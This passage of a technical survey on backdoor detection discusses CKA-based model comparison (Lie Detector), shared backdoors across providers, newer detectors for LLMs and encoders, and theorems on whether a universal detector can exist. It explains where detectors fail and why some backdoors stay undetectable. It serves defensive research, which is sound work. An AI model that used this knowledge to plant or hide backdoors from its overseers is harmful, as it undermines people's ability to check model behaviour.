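The autoregressive tests used LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, with the trigger in the image. Pixel values can change gradually, so searching for a mask and a pattern works much as it does for a classifier. A trigger phrase would raise the difficulties that DBS and PICCOLO were built to overcome, in addition to the much larger number of possible replies.

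Results varied among the larger models too. The detection rates Wang and colleagues report include 90% for CLIP and LLaVA and 80% for MiniGPT-4, although they describe their method as reaching 100% detection across six architectures.

Lie Detector also depends on gradient descent to find the trigger. Yan and colleagues found that such searches often fail on text classifiers when the developer trains more or less intensively on the poisoned data than usual. Comparing two models gives the search another signal, but the gradient may still not lead to the trigger.

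### How reliable is CKA?

Wang and colleagues state as a theorem that the CKA between two models is proportional to how well they agree on a task, but this is an empirical claim, and a study they cite only partly supports it. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA for every pair among 64 image models on 23 datasets and compared it with the difference between the two models' accuracies.

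On datasets with a narrow subject, such as flowers, models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy. On ImageNet, the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had a low CKA. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain enough clues for models to succeed in different ways. Two clean models could therefore have different features, and the detector would have to rely on the fine-tuning test to avoid a false alarm.

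They checked whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. Their main finding was that the training objective affected this more than architecture or model size did. Relative similarities carried over most consistently for self-supervised models and least consistently for comparisons between supervised and image-text models.

This matters if the two providers use different objectives, for example if one trains a classifier from scratch and the other adapts CLIP. The CKA between two clean models would then depend strongly on which images the institution used for the comparison, so a drop in CKA would be harder to interpret. Training both models the same way would avoid much of this problem, but would give up some of the generality that Wang and colleagues claim for CKA.

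Architecture can also affect CKA. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns, based on earlier research, that CKA can underestimate the similarity between different types of layer. Kornblith and colleagues found that it could still identify related layers in different architectures. These findings are compatible because the best-matching layer may have the highest CKA even if that value is low. Kornblith and colleagues also found that CKA between networks approaches 1 as the networks get wider, so two narrow models may look less alike than two wide ones for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

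A high CKA doesn't prove that a model is safe either. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that two layers with high CKA arrange examples similarly but may still compute different things. If the institution measures CKA on clean inputs, a backdoored model can look almost the same as a clean one, because the backdoor has little effect until the trigger appears. Lie Detector therefore has to search for the trigger before comparing the models.

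### When both models have the same backdoor

Lie Detector works best when only one of the models has a backdoor. If the models have different backdoors, each trigger should still affect them differently. But if they share a backdoor, its trigger may change both models' features in similar ways, so the CKA term would no longer reward finding it.

The output term could still guide the search to the trigger, at least for a classifier. Lie Detector would then work much like an ordinary trigger search followed by fine-tuning, and the second model would add little. For a text-generating model, even this would require the attacker's target text.

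Using two providers doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. In the outsourcing setup that Gu and colleagues considered, the customer supplies the training data, so both providers will train on any poisoned examples it contains. They might also collect the same poisoned documents from the internet, or start from the same backdoored public model.

For example, suppose each of two providers has a 1% chance of delivering a backdoored model. If the risks are independent, both models will have backdoors in one case in 10,000. If the whole risk comes from a public model that both providers start from, both will have backdoors in one case in 100, and they will share the same backdoor. Hiring a third provider who also starts from that model wouldn't reduce that risk.

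The institution also has to pay for two models. That may be reasonable for a small classifier, but much less so for a large language model. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository may not be able to find a second one similar enough to compare.

### Other detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods tend to cover a narrower range of models. *DEFUSE* handles image-only and image-text encoders with one procedure, but it needs a trusted second encoder and a generator that can reconstruct images. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) is also for self-supervised encoders. Its name recalls the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on similar representations whatever their training objective. If that were fully true, comparing models would be a good basis for a general detector, but Ciernik and colleagues found that whether the hypothesis holds depends on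 the dataset.

Functional attribution, a 2026 method by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, works on both image classifiers and text-generating models and doesn't need a known target. But it tests individual inputs, so it can't replace a check on a downloaded model whose trigger nobody has used yet.

A defender might also be able to make the second model instead of buying it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes another language model to match the suspect model's activations. It aims to work without assumptions about the trigger's shape or access to the poisoned training data. In a discussion of the work, its developers agreed that the method finds most of its targets but also raises many false alarms, because many of the flagged prompts resemble the trigger without activating the backdoor. In their test of prompts containing one backdoor's real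 trigger, the score was about 200 standard deviations above normal.

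## Is a universal detector possible in principle?

A universal detector would work against any backdoor, in any data, without assumptions about the trigger. Two theoretical arguments seem to conflict on whether one can exist. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no universal detector can exist, except for very simple data. Pan and colleagues (2023), in their paper on ASSET, argue that an error-free detector exists if clean and poisoned data never overlap.

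### Backdoor detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues describe model-level detection as a game. A fair coin flip determines whether a training set of $N$ examples is clean or backdoored. In a clean set, every example comes from a distribution $P_0$. In a backdoored set, each example comes from a different distribution, $P_b$, with probability $\gamma$ (the poisoning rate) and from $P_0$ otherwise. The defender receives the trained model and some extra clean examples and must decide whether the training set was backdoored, a task on which random guessing has an error rate of 50%.

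A universal detector must have a low error rate for every permitted pair of $P_0$ and $P_b$. No detector could succeed if the two were almost identical, so Pichler and colleagues require them to be far apart. They measure this with the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)=\sup_A\,|P_0(A)-P_b(A)|$$

This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of examples, $A$. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The game allows every pair with a distance of at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is a small number such as 0.001.

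They then make the defender's task easier by handing over the training set itself and an exact description of $P_0$. Anything that is impossible with this much information is also impossible with only a model and a few clean examples. Even so, a detector whose error rate is at most $r$ for every permitted pair can exist only if

$$N\ge\frac{\log 2r}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\log 2r)^2}{4}+(\beta|\mathcal X|-1)\log\frac{1}{2r}}$$

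Here $|\mathcal X|$ is the size of the alphabet, the number of possible examples. If the alphabet is infinite and $\beta$ is above zero, no training set is large enough, and every detector does no better than guessing for some pair. The table gives the result for an error rate of 10% and $\beta=0.001$.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | $10^{7398}$ | $10^{3697}$ |
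| MNIST (handwritten digits) | $10^{1888}$ | $10^{942}$ |
| Adult (census records) | $10^{22}$ | $10^{9}$ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | $10^{6}$ | about 60 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Only Iris, with 150 flowers, has enough examples to escape the bound.

Pichler and colleagues prove a similar result for sample-level detection. If half the cases are clean inputs to clean models and half are triggered inputs to backdoored ones, an infinite alphabet again leaves the worst-case error rate at 50%.

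### Why the proof works

Suppose there are $K$ possible examples, all equally common in clean data. The attacker picks a random list of $M=\beta K$ examples and draws every backdoored example from it. The list covers only a small part of the $K$ possible examples, so $P_b$ is far from $P_0$, as the rules require.

The defender doesn't know the list. To them, any single backdoored example is as likely to be one thing as another, just like a clean example. The only clue is repetition, because a short list produces duplicates sooner than the full alphabet does. If the training set is too small for the attacker to draw the same entry twice, it looks exactly like a clean set. Averaging over all possible lists gives

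$$r\ge\tfrac12\exp\!\Big(\frac{-N^2}{M-N}\Big)$$

and at least one list must be as bad for the detector as the average.

For example, with $10^{12}$ possible examples and $\beta=0.001$, the list has a billion entries. A training set of 1,000 examples leaves an error rate of at least 49.95%. With 50,000 examples, repeats are likely and this lower bound falls to about 4%.

The proof considers a very unusual kind of clean data. If every possible image is equally likely, almost all the images are noise, whereas real photographs occupy a tiny part of the alphabet. The definition also doesn't require $P_b$ to contain a trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that works for every pair, but it doesn't show that detecting a sticker on a traffic sign is hard. (In a separate toy example, Pichler and colleagues do construct a working backdoor that a known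 detector misses.)

They also prove that detection is possible if the alphabet is small enough. Their detector counts how often each possible example occurs and flags the training set if the frequencies are too far from $P_0$. It has an error rate of at most $r$ if

$$2|\mathcal X|\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2N\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}{|\mathcal X|^2}\Big)<r$$

With ten possible examples, a poisoning rate of 10% and $\beta=0.001$, about 26,500 training examples guarantee an error rate of 10%. With 100 possible examples, the same guarantee requires about 3.8 million. Counting therefore doesn't work for images, because they almost never repeat exactly.

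### A perfect test for a known pair

Pan and colleagues rely on Le Cam's bound, a standard result in statistics. If an example is equally likely to come from $P_0$ or $P_b$, the lowest error rate any test can achieve is

$$\tfrac12\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)\big)$$

The ASSET paper argues that adding a trigger moves an example outside the range of clean data. The clean and poisoned distributions then never overlap, so the distance between them is 1 and a detector's lowest possible error rate is zero. The paper states the condition that poisoned examples must not occur naturally in clean data, and presents ASSET as an attempt to find the perfect test using a set of clean examples.

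Pichler and colleagues apply the same result to whole training sets, so the two papers agree about what is possible for a known pair. In their proof, a defender who knew the attacker's list could check whether an example was on it. If every backdoored training set came entirely from the list, checking one example would give an error rate of at most 0.05%. Without the list, a defender with 1,000 examples does hardly better than guessing, because the test that works is different for each list.

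If clean and poisoned data never overlap, and the defender knows exactly which examples can occur in clean data, a single test that flags every other example works against every attacker. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover this case, because its bound disappears when $\beta$ is zero. But in practice, a defender has only a sample of clean data. If that sample contains no stop signs in snow, the defender can't tell from the sample alone whether the snow is a trigger.

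*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies detectors that learn only from clean examples and then have to spot examples from another distribution. It proves that no method can learn to do this in every case, however many clean examples it gets, even if the two distributions never overlap. An earlier paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), had proved a more limited version of this result.

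Extra assumptions can make learning possible. One is that every outlying example is more than some known distance $\tau$ from all clean data. A detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a known clean example and flag the rest. It never misses an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the known examples cover more of the range of clean data. Learning is also possible if one of the distributions is assumed to have a sufficiently smooth density.

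A backdoor can work without leaving such a gap. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows that if clean data vary only in some directions, a trigger in another direction can be arbitrarily small and still work. The poisoned examples then lie outside the clean data, as Pan and colleagues assume, but may be too close to it for a detector with a fixed $\tau$ to flag.

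Whether clean and poisoned data overlap also depends on the learning paradigm. In supervised learning, an example includes its label. A stop sign with a yellow note on it, labelled "speed limit", shouldn't occur in correctly labelled data. In contrastive learning on images alone, the example is only the photograph, and someone could easily photograph a stop sign with a note on it. The same is true of clean-label poisoning, where the poisoned examples have correct labels. If such photographs occur naturally, the distance between the distributions is below 1 and even the best test makes some errors.

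### When is a feature a backdoor?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a related argument without using the game. They say a trigger is just another feature of the data, so a defender cannot distinguish it from a natural feature without assuming something about one or the other.

In one demonstration, researchers pasted realistic hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model became more likely to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat. Cats in hats also occur in ordinary photographs, so it's unclear why a detector should flag such images. In another demonstration, the researchers left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to an image was enough to make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding deer antlers made CIFAR-10 models predict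 "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports natural counterparts for most kinds of deliberately planted backdoor.

Huang and colleagues found an accidental case in CC3M, a public set of captioned web images, by ranking the original images with a local outlier score and looking through the most unusual ones. The case consisted of 798 similar images, about 0.03% of the dataset, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", and nobody is known to have planted them.

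Huang and colleagues then adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a trigger that would make CLIP models match other images to this caption. The pattern they recovered from their own CC3M model worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. For a model released by the OpenCLIP project, the figure was 98.92%.

That public model was trained on a larger dataset, CC12M, so the 798 images counted in CC3M can't by themselves explain its behaviour, though similar images in CC12M might. Trigger inversion can also find patterns that work for a class with no backdoor, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the cake images were the cause. But the images did have the two properties that detectors look for, since they were outliers in feature space and the search found a trigger that led to their caption. Neither property shows whether anyone intended a backdoor. A defender might well want to remove the images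 anyway, but whether flagging them counts as a success or a false alarm depends on the definition of a backdoor.

### Choosing an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector needs an assumption and can fail when that assumption is false. Besides separable features and small triggers, they discuss the assumption that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, which clean-label poisoning can violate.

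They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. For a feature $\phi$, they define its strength as

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

where $g_\phi(k)$ is the model's average output on examples with the feature when $k$ training examples contain it. The output is the margin by which the model favours the example's label. A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because one more picture of it helps a lot, while one more picture with grass in it changes little. The assumption has a practical justification: if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger itself.

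If the assumption holds and a linear formula predicts well enough how each training example affects the model, the poisoned examples are the solution to a search problem. Solving this problem exactly takes too long, so the actual detector uses an approximate search.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small models for each. The estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of at least 97% in seven cases, but 60.9% in the eighth. In that case, the models had already trained on so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. When each model trained on 30% of the data instead of 50%, the AUC rose to 99.3%.

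Those figures came from checking the assumption with the true list of poisoned images. The detector, which had to find the images without that list, had AUCs between 74.4% and 95.5%. After it removed the highest-scoring images, retrained models classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly in all eight cases, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. The procedure requires training too many models to be practical for a large language model, and its definition of strength needs a label for each example.

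### What follows for detectors that state their assumptions

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) note in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that cryptographic results show some backdoors can be made undetectable, but that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. A detector can still work when a suitable assumption holds, and under some assumptions it has guarantees.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who must decide whether a particular input to a model is the trigger. No defence is possible in their game if the attacker can choose the trigger freely. They therefore assume that the trigger is a random input, chosen before the attacker alters the model. The altered model may disagree with the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. A defender with unlimited computing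 time can then almost always succeed if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible way. If $d$ is one million, the guarantee requires the backdoor to affect far fewer than one in a million ordinary inputs. Larger networks can have a larger VC dimension, which weakens the guarantee.

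*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more encouraging for defenders when a model learns a backdoor only from the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples can teach the model which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender's model distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs about as well as the attacker's. For a trigger based on sentence structure, the backdoored models were 86% accurate and the defender's models 84%.

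But the defender in Kaneko's setting already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier incident. The result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also doesn't directly cover contrastive training on unlabelled images.

Users can better judge where a detector should work when its assumptions are clear. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes a detector for an authority that decides which dataset and architecture a model provider must use. The paper acknowledges that its experiments can't cover every kind of backdoor a provider might choose. Someone who downloads a finished model can't set the dataset or architecture, so the results may not apply to them.

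The impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues holds for any training algorithm, so it can't explain why a detector such as ABL works on a supervised classifier and fails on a contrastive encoder. A developer has to test whether a detector's assumption still holds under a new training method, on both clean and backdoored models. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences are tested only on backdoored models, which leaves their false positive rates on clean models unknown.
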